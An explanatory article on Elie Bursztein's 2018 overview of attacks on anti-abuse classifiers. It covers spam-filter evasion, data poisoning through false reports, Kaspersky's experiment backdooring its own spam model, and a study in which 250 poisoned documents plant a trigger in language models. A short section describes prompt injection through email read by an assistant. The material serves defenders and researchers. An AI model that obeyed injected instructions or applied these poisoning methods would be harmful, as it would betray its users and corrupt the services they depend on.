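# Elie Bursztein's 2018 overview of attacks on machine learning systems and its lessons for defenders

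## The 2018 series and the classifiers it describes

Elie Bursztein is a computer security researcher at Google. In April and May 2018, when he led the company's anti-abuse research, he published four blog posts on using machine learning against spam, fraud and other misuse of online services, and on how attackers fight back. Machine learning software derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. The posts deal mostly with classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, after training on labeled examples. Nearly everything in the series follows from the fact that attackers adapt to classifiers, as spammers do when they rewrite their messages to get past a spam filter. A classifier that recognizes animals does not have this problem, because cats do not change their appearance to evade it.

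Bursztein joined Google in 2011. In *Lessons learned while protecting Gmail* (2016), Bursztein, Lidzborski and Eranti drew on more than a decade of protecting the mail service. In 2020 Bursztein gave a talk on the malicious documents that attackers send to Gmail users. RSA Conference's speaker page *Elie Bursztein* lists his current role as AI Cybersecurity Technical and Research Lead for Google and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which he joined in 2023.

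The series grew out of Bursztein's talk *How to successfully harness AI to combat fraud and abuse* (2018), given that April at the RSA Conference, a large annual meeting of the security industry. He wrote the posts as an overview for newcomers and deliberately left out the technical detail. Ian Goodfellow, who led Google's research on adversarial machine learning, gave a companion talk at the same conference about attacks on the models themselves. Bursztein and Goodfellow (2018) summarized both talks on Google's security blog in *Leveraging AI to protect our users and the web*. In *Attacks against machine learning*, the last of the four posts, Bursztein (2018) told readers that there had never been a better time to start using AI for defense. Goodfellow (2018) was less optimistic, and ended *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* by warning that current defenses against fooling a model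 "are not practical".

### From examples to a blocked message

Training starts with past examples, such as messages labeled as spam or not spam. A learning algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The parameters then stay fixed, and the model computes a score for each new message from features such as its words, its links and its sender's record. Scores typically range from 0 to 1, with higher scores for messages more likely to be spam.

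Most services turn that score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold, as Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictive Response Optimization*, drawing on their work at Meta. With a threshold of 0.9, a message that scores 0.95 goes to the spam folder and one that scores 0.85 reaches the inbox. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 would catch the second message too, along with any legitimate newsletter that scores 0.82. An operator can choose the threshold to limit such mistakes, for instance by using the lowest value at which the filter blocks no more than one harmless message in a thousand. The parameters and the threshold together determine the decision boundary, which separates what the classifier treats as good from what it treats as bad.

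Retraining repeats the process with newer examples, some of them labeled by users. Umapathy and Somanchi (2015) told users on the official Gmail blog that clicking "Report spam" or "Not spam" helps train the filter. Each click labels an example, and enough of these labels move the boundary in the next version of the model. Users, including attackers, can therefore influence the training slightly.

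### Ten challenges

Bursztein groups the difficulties by the order in which a team building such a system meets them.

| Stage | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Training | Attacks keep changing; reliable labels are scarce; abuse is ill defined; some products offer few features |
| Operation | Balancing the two kinds of error; explaining why the classifier blocked something |
| Attacks on the classifier | Adversarial inputs; model skewing; feedback weaponization; model stealing |

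The attacks are inputs crafted to fool a trained classifier, pollution of its training data (skewing), false reports against innocent users (weaponization), and attempts to copy the model or expose its training data. The last post sorts them into three classes because it treats skewing and weaponization as forms of data poisoning.

To show how quickly attacks change, Bursztein reported that 97% of the malicious attachments Gmail blocked on a given day differed from those it had blocked the day before. He added that most were variations on recent attacks, so a model that generalizes well and retrains often can still catch them. Google's *Improving Malicious Document Detection in Gmail with Deep Learning* (2020) put the share at 63%, but for documents only. The narrower scope does not seem to explain the gap. Documents made up 58% of the malware aimed at Gmail users, so even if all the other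 malicious files had been new each day, the overall share of new files would have been about 79%. Attackers may have slowed down, or Google may have changed how it counted. Neither figure comes with a definition of "different", and one altered byte is enough to make two files differ. Even at the lower figure, defenders would still need to retrain their models continually.

Labels are scarce because attackers imitate real users. Bursztein asked his readers which of two gushing app reviews was fake, when both were real. Engineers can look for items that resemble known abuse, but they may label good content as bad if they search too broadly. They can also set up honeypots, decoys that only attackers have reason to interact with, though the attacks these collect may not resemble attacks on the real service.

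Even honest labelers disagree about what counts as abuse. "I am going to kill you" is banter between friends in a video game but a threat in a serious argument, and many Gmail users report mailing lists they joined willingly as spam. In 2015, Gmail offered easy ways to unsubscribe and to block a sender, which took some of those cases out of the spam reports. Other products provide little content for a classifier to analyze. A fake view of a YouTube video has no text, so the defender must rely on network addresses, the order of a user's actions, or a model that learns only normal behavior and flags departures from it.

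Facebook faced similar problems. In a talk about its work, *You Can't Just Turn the Crank*, Freeman (2018) asked how to obtain good labels and how to stop adversaries from learning how a classifier behaves. He also raised a problem with constant retraining: a model trained only on the latest attacks may stop detecting older ones.

### The case for AI

In *Why AI is the key to robust anti-abuse defenses*, Bursztein (2018) argues that AI is key to defenses that keep up with users' expectations and increasingly sophisticated attacks. He gives three reasons. A classifier can generalize from examples to a concept that nobody can define exactly, such as spam. It can extrapolate from past attacks to new ones. It can also combine many signals, including those whose meanings depend on one another. For example, a link to a login page may be harmless from an old correspondent but suspicious from a stranger.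 A linear classifier, which adds up points for each feature, misses this interaction unless an engineer adds it by hand. A deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of computation, can learn it. Bursztein calls the resulting combination optimal, but that is too strong because training guarantees no more than a good fit to past data.

Bursztein's opening story is shaky evidence. He says *The New York Times* closed its comment sections in September 2017 because of trolls, then reopened and extended them thanks to Perspective, a tool from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. But Poynter (2017) reported in June 2017 that the newspaper was already expanding its comments with Jigsaw's technology. Human moderators also stayed in charge, using the scores to decide which of some 11,000 daily comments to look at. Perspective will close at the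 end of 2026; Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites weaker demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced.

Gmail is a better example. In the 2016 slides, Bursztein and colleagues split the filter's 99.9% detection of spam into 91.7% from a large linear classifier, a further 4.7% from a system of rules and a further 3.5% from deep learning. Each figure measures what a component adds to the others, not what it would catch alone. If the components run in the order listed, then out of a million spam messages the linear classifier stops 917,000, the rules 47,000 more and deep learning another 35,000, which leaves 1,000. Without deep learning, 36,000 would get through, so its 3.5 percentage points cut the spam that reaches users to roughly a thirty-sixth.

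By the same numbers, rules written by people still added more than deep learning did, and most of the filtering was done by a linear model, a much older technique. The claim that "AI is key" therefore holds comfortably for machine learning in general, but for deep learning it holds only on the hardest few percent of spam, which is the part that users notice.

Google has since added more models. Amadeo (2023), in *Gmail’s AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years*, reported that a new text-processing component increased spam detection by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, credited a language model with blocking 20% more spam than before. These gains are hard to reconcile with the overall blocking rate, which Google gave as 99.9% in 2016, 2020 and 2024. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam cannot stop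 another 20% of the same spam, so the percentages must have a different base, which Google does not state. Attackers also have access to language models. According to Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026), Google has sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group that it accuses of using its Gemini model.

### Two kinds of mistake

A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a legitimate item and a false negative when it lets an attack through. Raising the threshold for blocking lets through more good mail but also more spam. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, calls the balance between the two errors the most important decision in deploying a classifier. Gmail puts more weight on avoiding false positives, because its users hate to miss an important message and do not much mind deleting occasional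 spam. Bursztein gives its false positive rate as 0.05% and its false negative rate as 0.1%. At those rates, out of a million good messages and a million spam messages, 500 good messages would go to the spam folder and 1,000 spam messages would reach inboxes.

The 0.1% could mean two things, however. Umapathy and Somanchi used it as an upper limit on the share of inbox mail that is spam, whereas a false negative rate is the share of spam that gets through. The two are almost equal when there are as many good messages as bad. If there are four spam messages for every good one, a filter that lets through 0.1% of the spam would leave an inbox that is about 0.4% spam, and keeping the inbox to 0.1% would require a false negative rate near 0.025%.

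The original post's main example is account recovery, where a classifier decides whether a person locked out of an account is really its owner. Bursztein calls a hacker let in a "false positive" and an owner turned away a "false negative", the opposite of his usage for Gmail a few paragraphs later. In his example, which uses made-up numbers, the system wrongly refuses 0.3% of owners and wrongly admits 0.3% of hackers. Cutting refusals to 0.2% raises break-ins to only 0.42%, but cutting them to 0.1% raises break-ins to 2%. For a million owners and a million hackers, total mistakes rise from 6,000 to 6,200 and then to 21,000. Because a break-in does far more harm than a refusal, he would tune this classifier to be cautious.

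### Blocking is one response among several

The other operating challenge is explaining decisions to users. A score does not show why a message disappeared, so Bursztein suggests comparing the blocked item with known attacks, training separate models for separate kinds of attack, or analyzing which parts of the input led to the score. He describes abuse fighting here as fundamentally a binary decision: "you either block something or you don't." That was a common view at the time. Freeman also spoke in 2018 of seeking a "binary response" to each request.

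Freeman later became a co-author of the Meta paper, which rejects that framing. Wilson and colleagues argue that detection is only a step, and that the real task is to choose among responses: do nothing, show a warning, demand a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), send a code by text message, disable the account. Their system predicts, for each account and each response, how much abuse will follow and how much harm to legitimate use. It then favors the response with the lowest value of

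predicted abuse + *w* × predicted cost

In their running example, abuse is the number of spam posts, cost is the number of good posts blocked, and *w* is the number of spam posts the company would accept to avoid blocking one good post. Suppose *w* is 10. If disabling an account would prevent eight spam posts and block one good one, the sum is −8 + 10 = 2, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. If a CAPTCHA would prevent five spam posts and block an average of 0.2 good ones, the sum is −5 + 2 = −3, so the system chooses the CAPTCHA. A classifier with a single threshold cannot reach that answer. The system also adds some randomness to its predictions so that it keeps trying less familiar responses and can detect when attackers have learned to get around one it uses often.

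Meta tested the system in 2023 against scraping, the automated collection of users' data. The trials covered only accounts that existing classifiers had flagged as automated, at thresholds where at least 90% of flags were correct. A random half of these accounts received responses from hand-written rules, and the other half received responses from the new system. The results below cover two weeks on each network.

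| | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the trial | about 1.09 million | about 990,000 |
| Responses under the old rules | disable or do nothing | disable, send through account recovery, or do nothing |
| Scraping requests per account, weighted by data exposed | 16,700 → 6,830 (−59%) | 3,540 → 3,380 (−4.5%) |
| Days active per account | +1.4% | −0.4%, not statistically significant |

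The 59% figure overstates the system's benefit. Wilson and colleagues attribute the gap between the networks to Instagram's rudimentary rules and to the greater effort they had put into tuning the Instagram version. The Instagram trial also changed two things at once, adding more kinds of response and a learned way of choosing among them. A separate experiment better isolates the effect of having more responses. When the team added a warning notice to those already available on Instagram, scraping fell by a further 15%. A month later, after some scrapers had learned to get past the warning, the system used it in 4% of cases, down from 13%.

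This design still needs classifiers, because they pick out the suspects and their scores feed the predictions. The trials weaken the case for turning a two-way classification into a two-way response, and Bursztein's own advice already departs from that practice. He recommends handing uncertain, high-stakes cases to a human reviewer, letting users appeal, and showing warnings inside the product, all of which lie between blocking and not blocking. Gmail has since gone further in that direction. Wen describes a model, introduced in late 2024, that weighs hundreds of signals after the filter flags a risky message and then selects the protections to apply.

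## Adversarial inputs: evading a trained classifier

An adversarial input is designed to fool a trained classifier without changing the model. Bursztein distinguishes mutated inputs, which are variations on a known attack, from zero-day inputs, which nobody has seen before. Training on past attacks gives a classifier some information about mutated inputs but may give it none about zero-day inputs.

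Bursztein describes a spammer who used a variation on an old trick against Gmail. The spammer noticed that when the same attachment appeared several times in a multipart email, Gmail displayed only the last copy. He added an invisible first copy containing the domain names of many reputable websites. Recipients saw ordinary spam, but the filter also processed the hidden names.

Bursztein classes this as keyword stuffing, or padding a message with innocent terms until they outweigh the suspicious ones. In a made-up example, a linear classifier adds 4 points for a dubious link and 3 for a sales phrase, and blocks any message that reaches 5. A spam message with both scores 7. Adding twenty reputable domains at −0.2 points each lowers the score to 3, so the message gets through with its visible text unchanged. This version of the attack relied on a difference between what the filter processed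 and what Gmail displayed, so removing that difference would stop it without retraining.

### Disguise as a service

Most attackers do not have to find such gaps themselves. Bursztein describes an underground trade in files that its sellers call "fully undetectable". Some services test a customer's file against all the common antivirus programs. Others sell packers, some with a warranty, that rewrite a malicious document until scanners no longer recognize it. A ready-made kit costs $400 to $5,000, according to the slides of his 2020 RSA talk, Google's *Malicious Documents Trends*. These kits produce documents with scrambled commands and with junk code that gives each copy a new fingerprint. Such tools probably help explain why 63% of the malicious documents that Gmail blocked differed from day to day.

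Attackers test and adjust their inputs until one evades the classifier, so Bursztein wants defenders to make this testing slow and uninformative. He proposes that they reveal little information, limit the number of attempts and combine several kinds of detector.

### Making the search expensive

A spammer who can see a filter's score can improve a message one word at a time. If the score drops from 0.97 to 0.95, he knows the change helped, even though the filter blocks both versions. If the service reports only that it blocked the message, he learns nothing until a version gets through. Bursztein therefore advises against returning confidence values or detailed error codes, and recommends delaying any feedback as long as possible.

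OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, gives similar advice in *Input threats*, but warns that attackers can still estimate a hidden score by submitting many slightly different inputs and watching for the result to change. It considers this kind of defense fragile on its own. Secrecy also hurts honest users, since an error message too vague to help a spammer will not help a legitimate sender either. Some feedback is impossible to withhold, because anyone can open a Gmail account, send it a message and see which folder it lands in, and the underground testing services can run antivirus programs on their own machines.

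Defenders can limit probing by capping how often one account or network address can try, or by requiring a CAPTCHA from anyone who posts too frequently. In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts takes about a week at one attempt a minute. But the limit usually applies to each account, so an attacker with 100 accounts would finish in 100 minutes. Bursztein acknowledges that rate limits are a major reason for the busy black markets in accounts and network addresses, and that they give criminals a motive to take over ordinary people's computers. The limits still help, since accounts cost money, but they indirectly harm the people whose computers and accounts attackers hijack. They don't stop an attacker who perfects an input on a similar model of his own and then needs only one try on the real one.

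In theory, combining detectors is the most promising defense. Bursztein recommends using sender reputation, classifiers, hand-written rules and anomaly detection together, as Gmail does, so that an attack has to get past all of them. This helps less if the detectors miss the same attacks. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks.

| Relation between the errors | Calculation | Missed by all three | Average attempts until one gets through |
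|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% × 10% × 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Each miss raises the next detector's chance of missing to 50% | 10% × 50% × 50% | 2.5% | 40 |
| All three miss the same attacks | 10% × 100% × 100% | 10% | 10 |

Multiplying the three rates is correct only in the first row. Attackers have good reason to push a system toward the last row by looking for changes that fool all the detectors at once, such as sending a freshly disguised file from a hijacked account with a good reputation. Once they find such an input, they send it in bulk, and the average miss rate over past attacks no longer describes the incoming ones. The last column also shows why the three defenses belong together. More detectors increase the number of attempts an attacker needs, and rate limits make each attempt harder to make.

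More detectors can also mean more false positives. If any one of three detectors can block a message, and each wrongly blocks 0.05% of good mail, together they can wrongly block up to 0.15%. Gmail instead sends its malware scanners' results to a decision engine, which weighs them to reach a verdict. It opens suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where software can monitor what they do, only when scanning alone is not enough.

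### What a new detector added to Gmail

Google has published rare data on how much deployed detectors of malicious documents overlap. At the end of 2019, it added a deep-learning scanner for Office files alongside its older scanners. By early 2020, the new scanner was increasing detections by about 10% on a typical day and by more than 150% at peak. In *How AI helps keeping Gmail inboxes malware free*, presented at the International Cybersecurity Forum in 2023, Bursztein reported that of the malicious Office documents Gmail detected in 2021, the new scanner alone caught 36%, the other scanners alone caught 11.7%, and both caught 52.2%.

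The new scanner and the others therefore each caught many documents that the other side missed, which supports combining them. But these percentages cover only documents that at least one scanner caught. Among the documents the new scanner caught, the others missed 36 for every 52.2 they detected. If the same ratio held among the documents the new scanner missed, roughly 8 documents would have escaped every scanner for every 100 that at least one caught. The number would be higher if the scanners tended to miss the same files. Gmail may still have stopped some of the messages carrying those documents for other reasons, such as being spam.

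The talk also describes a contest with Emotet, a criminal operation that spread malware by email. In 2020 Emotet relied on Office macros (small programs inside documents) written in Microsoft's usual macro language. After police disrupted the operation, it returned in 2021 with an older type of Excel macro and scattered the code across the cells of a spreadsheet. Google extended its scanner to handle these files. Within days of the launch, in January 2022, Emotet sent more than 300,000 spreadsheets that evaded the other scanners.

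That is good evidence that a learned model can catch variations that other tools miss. But its ability to generalize has limits, because engineers first had to add support for reading the format. The model can also generalize too far. In one case from the 2020 slides, the scanner treated the mere mention of ".dll", the file ending of Windows program libraries, as malicious. Bursztein told his 2023 audience that attackers sometimes evade the scanner and that it is not a complete defense. By then malicious PDFs had overtaken malicious Office files, so the attackers had partly moved to another format.

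### Attacks without precedent

Bursztein writes that new attacks are rare but can be devastating, and that two kinds of event tend to trigger them. The first is the launch of a new product or feature, which attackers can probe before the defender has any examples of abuse. The second is a rise in the potential reward, which can make a previously pointless attack worthwhile. He does not think defenders can predict which attack will succeed, so he mostly recommends ways to prepare.

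Bursztein's first remedy is a tested incident response plan that lists whom to call and lets staff delay or halt processing while they repair the classifier. For new products, he suggests transfer learning, which reuses a model or data from a related task. For example, a team launching a comment section could start with a public collection of toxic comments. This gives some protection on the first day, but only against abuse similar to what has already been seen elsewhere. His last remedy is anomaly detection, which needs no examples of the attack because it models only normal activity.

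His main example is the misuse of Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, to mine cryptocurrency in 2017. Miners earn coins by doing large amounts of computation. Mining on rented machines normally loses money because the rent exceeds the value of the coins. When the price of bitcoin passed $10,000 late that year, computing time became well worth stealing. Attackers abused Google's free tier, paid with stolen credit cards, broke into customers' computers and took over customers' accounts through phishing. Thousands of people watched YouTube tutorials on mining with Google Cloud.

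Google had not foreseen mining abuse on this scale, but it already had an anomaly detector monitoring its cloud machines. When a machine starts mining, its pattern of resource use changes sharply, however the attacker obtained the machine. Google used that change to find the miners, curb the abuse, keep the platform stable and warn customers whose machines had been compromised. Bursztein doesn't say how many miners the detector caught or how many false alarms it raised, so it is hard to say how well it worked. Mining is also easier to detect this way than spam, because a miner has to use a lot of computing power, whereas a spammer can make a message look like normal mail. OWASP says that anomaly detection often fails against evasion, since attackers design those inputs to resemble legitimate ones.

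Bursztein's other example, the Massachusetts lottery game Cash WinFall, does not fit the lesson he draws from it. If nobody had won the jackpot by the time it reached $2 million, it "rolled down" into the smaller prizes. In those weeks a $2 ticket was worth about $2.30 on average. A group that began at MIT bought enough tickets to force a roll-down before anyone expected one, and Bursztein writes that the lottery detected the resulting anomalies.

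The state's inspector general found that lottery officials had known about the betting syndicates since 2005, according to The Tech's *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall's flaws* (2012). In August 2010, the lottery knew that the group was stockpiling some 700,000 tickets because it had to approve the extra sales at the shops involved. The department that approved them did not tell the staff who forecast jackpots for the public. In its *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General*, the Massachusetts Office of the State Treasurer conceded that the lottery stayed passive until *The Boston Globe* exposed the matter in 2011, but noted that the game had worked as designed and made money for the state. WinFall therefore supports Bursztein's first remedy better than his third, because the anomaly was plain enough but nobody had the job, or much incentive, to act on it.

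### Changes too small to notice

Researchers usually use "adversarial example" more narrowly, to mean a misclassified input that differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, it is a changed image *x* + *δ* that the model no longer labels *y*, where no value in *δ* exceeds a small limit *ε* in magnitude. A common limit is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale of color values, a change people barely notice. Bursztein wrote in 2018 that "we don't yet have an effective way of defending against such attacks". He cited research suggesting that image-recognition networks learn superficial regularities in their training data rather than the concepts a person would use. He also pointed out that it is hard to make a network behave well on every possible input when training covers only a tiny fraction of them.

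Eight years later, his statement needs only a small amendment. Researchers have repeatedly broken each other's proposed defenses, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. The main exception is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. It scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of change that were absent from training. Other methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but typically only for changes even smaller than those a person would fail to notice.

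Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this drop for 186 defended models published up to 2024. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model correctly labels 75.28% of images under attack and 93.6% of unaltered images. The best undefended model correctly labels 99.5% of unaltered images, so the defended model makes nearly thirteen times as many mistakes on them.

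Some of that gap comes from comparing different designs. The defended models in the same CIFAR-10 test lose an average of 12 percentage points compared with the best undefended model, but 7.6 points compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design. These numbers come from classifying photographs and do not transfer directly to email, but an operator that aims to misplace only 0.05% of good mail could not accept a loss anywhere near that size.

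Spammers can rewrite a whole message, not just make small changes, as long as the reader still understands the pitch. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position* that a robust model must resist small changes, but that this is not sufficient. They consider even the "toy" problem of resisting small changes largely unsolved.

### Resisting altered spelling

Bursztein's later research addressed a more manageable part of the problem, in which spammers misspell words, insert invisible characters and swap letters for lookalikes from other alphabets. These changes help spam evade classifiers because most language software splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and a word with one altered letter breaks into unfamiliar pieces.

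*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the vocabulary with a text encoder that works from characters. The encoder writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits and uses up to 16 characters per word, which makes 384 digits. A small neural network then compresses these into 256 numbers. The network trains on pairs of variants of the same word, many with typing errors, and learns to give both variants nearly the same numbers. A classifier trained on these numbers can then treat a misspelled word much like the original.

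The team tested the encoder on a small model that sorts news stories by topic, using three published methods of altering characters. The attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time on average, compared with 71.3% with SentencePiece, a widely used vocabulary-based method. The character encoding alone, without the small network, lowered the rate to 45.6%, so nearly all of the gain in this test came from dropping the vocabulary.

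The paper also explains the 38% improvement that Google announced for Gmail. On Google's internal test data, at a false positive rate of 0.80%, the encoder cut the share of spam that one model missed from roughly 1.3% to 0.8%. That drop of about 0.51 percentage points is 38% of the spam the previous version had missed. The false positive rate in the test was sixteen times the rate Bursztein gave for Gmail as a whole, which suggests that the figures describe one component rather than the complete filter. Google (2023) added that the change cut the model's use of the company's specialized AI chips by 83%, a good reason to adopt it even without the gain in detection. The encoder does not address every trick in this section, since the reputable domains in the hidden attachment were presumably spelled correctly.

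### Instructions hidden in data

The 2018 posts do not cover prompt injection, a form of attack that arrived with language models. An attacker puts instructions into text that a model will process, such as an email that an AI assistant is summarizing, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. OWASP separates this from evasion, in which the attacker supplies misleading data rather than commands. Prompt injection can also do more damage than getting a spam filter to misfile a message, because an assistant may be able to send email itself.

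Rando and colleagues argue that such attacks are harder to defend against than altered images because there is no agreed limit on what the attacker may write, success is harder to define, and people still find attacks that automated searches miss. Defenders therefore cannot rely on software to find the worst case when they test their own systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticizes the common practice of testing defenses against fixed lists of known malicious prompts. A spam filter tested only on last year's spam would look just as good, but Bursztein's account of mutated inputs explains why that result would be little evidence that the filter works against new spam.

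Rate limits are the least helpful of his three defenses here, since a prompt injection may need only one try. OWASP's guidance focuses more on limiting what a system can do after an attack succeeds, for example by restricting the tools an AI agent can use and requiring a person's approval before any step that cannot be undone.

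## Data poisoning: model skewing and feedback weaponization

Attackers who cannot get a message past a classifier can try to change the classifier by corrupting the data or feedback it learns from, which is called data poisoning. Bursztein divides it into two types, both of which Google had seen in practice. In model skewing, attackers pollute the training data to move the decision boundary in their favor. In feedback weaponization, they abuse reports, ratings or similar signals to get legitimate users or content penalized.

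### False "not spam" reports

Bursztein's example of model skewing comes from Gmail, where some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say how many reports or accounts the attempts involved, how Google recognized them, or whether any of them let more spam through.

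Outside evidence suggests that the practice was already happening on a large scale by 2011. In *Spam or ham?* (2011), Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider. Spammers were using bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let their network addresses keep sending for longer. The researchers' detection method flagged 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

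*The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's filter by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, helps explain why the "not spam" button attracts spammers. It reports that clicks on the reporting buttons label training examples and also feed a running score of each sender's reputation, and that this score can change very quickly. False votes can thus help a spammer before the filter is retrained. Honest votes are also scarce, since many people never use the buttons and many hardly ever open their spam folder. Someone who leaves spam in that folder casts no vote against it, so there may be few honest votes to offset a false "not spam" report.

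### Three defenses against skewing

Bursztein's first recommendation is to prevent a small group of users or network addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. A service can cap the number of examples each user contributes, or give less weight to each additional report from the same user. Suppose 10,000 honest users each report one message from a spam campaign as spam, while a spammer files 100 false "not spam" reports from each of 200 accounts. The 20,000 false reports would outnumber the honest ones two to one, but a cap of one report per account would reduce them to 200.

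| Rule | Weight of honest reports | Weight of false reports | Spammer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10,000 | 20,000 | 67% |
| At most 5 reports per user | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Each report counts half as much as the user's previous one | 10,000 | just under 400 | just under 4% |

With the cap, the spammer would need 4,000 accounts to regain the original 20,000 reports. That makes the attack harder, but the largest groups could still manage it. If 2% of the accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues flagged each filed a single report, they would outvote the honest users under any of these rules. The cap also discards useful information, because a conscientious user who correctly reports 40 messages has only five of those reports counted.

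Bursztein also advises comparing each new classifier with the one it will replace. In a dark launch, the new model scores live traffic but the service ignores its output, so engineers can see where the two models disagree. They can also run an A/B test, in which the new model handles a fraction of the traffic, or a backtest on past data. A disagreement does not show which model is right. If a new spam filter lets through more mail, spammers may have skewed it, or it may have stopped blocking legitimate messages, and someone has to read the messages to find out. An attacker could also move the decision boundary so little at each retraining that no single comparison looks alarming.

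A golden dataset, a curated set of attacks and normal content that a new model must classify correctly before release, can catch that kind of slow drift. Because the standard stays the same from one release to the next, small shifts can accumulate until a model fails the test. But the set can only detect drift on the kinds of content it contains, and its labels must not come from the reports that attackers are trying to corrupt.

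### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

The security company Kaspersky came closest to testing this advice when it poisoned one of its own spam models. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on the company's research site, Securelist, lists nearly the same three defenses and describes how well they worked.

The model, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that holds back suspicious email while Kaspersky updates its other filters. It uses only technical headers: their order, the name of the sender's mail program and the Message-Id, a unique identifier. Its training labels come from Kaspersky's main spam engine, so users don't have to report anything. In the scenario, an attacker wants a rival company's email to be quarantined. He imitates the rival's headers, fills the messages with obvious spam and sends them to Kaspersky's customers. The engine correctly labels them as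 spam, and the model learns to associate headers like the rival's with spam.

Plain skewing required about 5% poisoned data. In a training set of 100 million emails, that means sending more than 5 million messages, which Kaspersky's monitoring would probably detect. The team then tried a backdoor, a hidden rule planted through training data that acts only when a chosen marker is present. Some mail programs write a timestamp into the Message-Id, so the team used the model's release date as the marker. This version needed only 0.1% poisoned data, or 100,000 messages in a set of the same size. But when the model relied on the timestamp alone, it also quarantined more mail from other companies whose Message-Ids began with a timestamp, which might expose the attack.

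Neither attack noticeably changed the model's precision (the share of its spam verdicts that are correct) or recall (the share of spam it catches). This is partly because the team added the same proportion of poisoned messages, labeled as spam, to the test data, as would happen if the training and test data came from the same stream of mail. The test therefore counted it as correct when the model quarantined the victim's mail. This is a good reason not to rely on automatically collected test data, but weaker evidence against a golden dataset with carefully checked labels. Kaspersky saw the damage when it ran the victim's real emails through the model, but a defender who does not know the victim in advance may have no such emails in the golden dataset. Securelist also questions how long any fixed dataset stays current as mail changes.

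An attacker is unlikely to know the release date, so the team also tried a marker dated one year later. Nothing unusual appeared in testing. Dark launches and A/B tests are little help because no message with the marker arrives while they run. The experiment did not show that the poison would still work a year later. A service that retrains often would have replaced the model by then, although the poisoned examples might remain in its training data.

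Kaspersky looked for a better way to compare models before release. On large samples, standard statistical tests showed significant differences even between two clean models. On small samples they often showed none, because the sample might not include any of the targeted messages. The team settled on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to turn it into another. Suppose a new model raises the scores of 10 out of 1,000 legitimate emails from 0.1 to 0.9 and leaves the rest unchanged. The distance is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which would stand out if clean models from different periods usually differed by no more than 0.002.

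The team worked out the normal range from clean models this way, then checked the poisoned models against it. The check detected the skewing and the release-date backdoor but missed the delayed backdoor, which had not yet changed any scores. For that case, Securelist recommends auditing the training data for possible markers.

### A small share of messages, a large share of words

Limits on an attacker's share also depend on what the defender counts. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Before some smoothing for rare words, the score is

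*s* / (*s* + *h*)

where *s* is the share of spam messages containing the word and *h* is the share of legitimate messages containing it. Take 5,000 messages of each kind, with "meeting" in 5 of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. Its score is 0.1% / (0.1% + 0.4%) = 0.2, which suggests legitimate mail. Now an attacker sends 101 spam messages that each contain a whole dictionary. The word appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, or about 2.1%, and its score rises to 0.84. The same happens to thousands of other ordinary words, although every attack message carries the correct label.

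In the experiment, attack messages built from 90,000 common words made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough to make most people turn it off. When attack messages made up 2% of the set, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so at 1% they would have contained roughly three times as many. Limiting message length would therefore remove much of the attack's influence, most of which a cap on messages per sender would miss.

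Nelson and colleagues also tried a focused attack, which a contractor might use to keep a competitor's bid from being seen. The attacker sends spam containing words he expects the bid to contain. With 300 such messages against a mailbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets, though there were only 20 targets.

Their main defense is to test each message before training on it. The defender trains a small filter with and without the message, compares the errors on 50 other emails, and rejects the message if it adds too many errors. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary message and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the focused attack, because that attack affects a future email that is not in the test set, and a golden dataset has the same weakness.

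### When the number matters more than the share

Bursztein's advice assumes that an attacker who controls a small fraction of the training data can do little harm. That is reasonable for skewing, because labels from honest users on similar messages offset the false ones. It may not hold for a backdoor, because hardly any honest user's example contains the marker that triggers it.

Research on language models supports this distinction. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents that paired a trigger phrase with random text, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but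 250 worked at every size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest.

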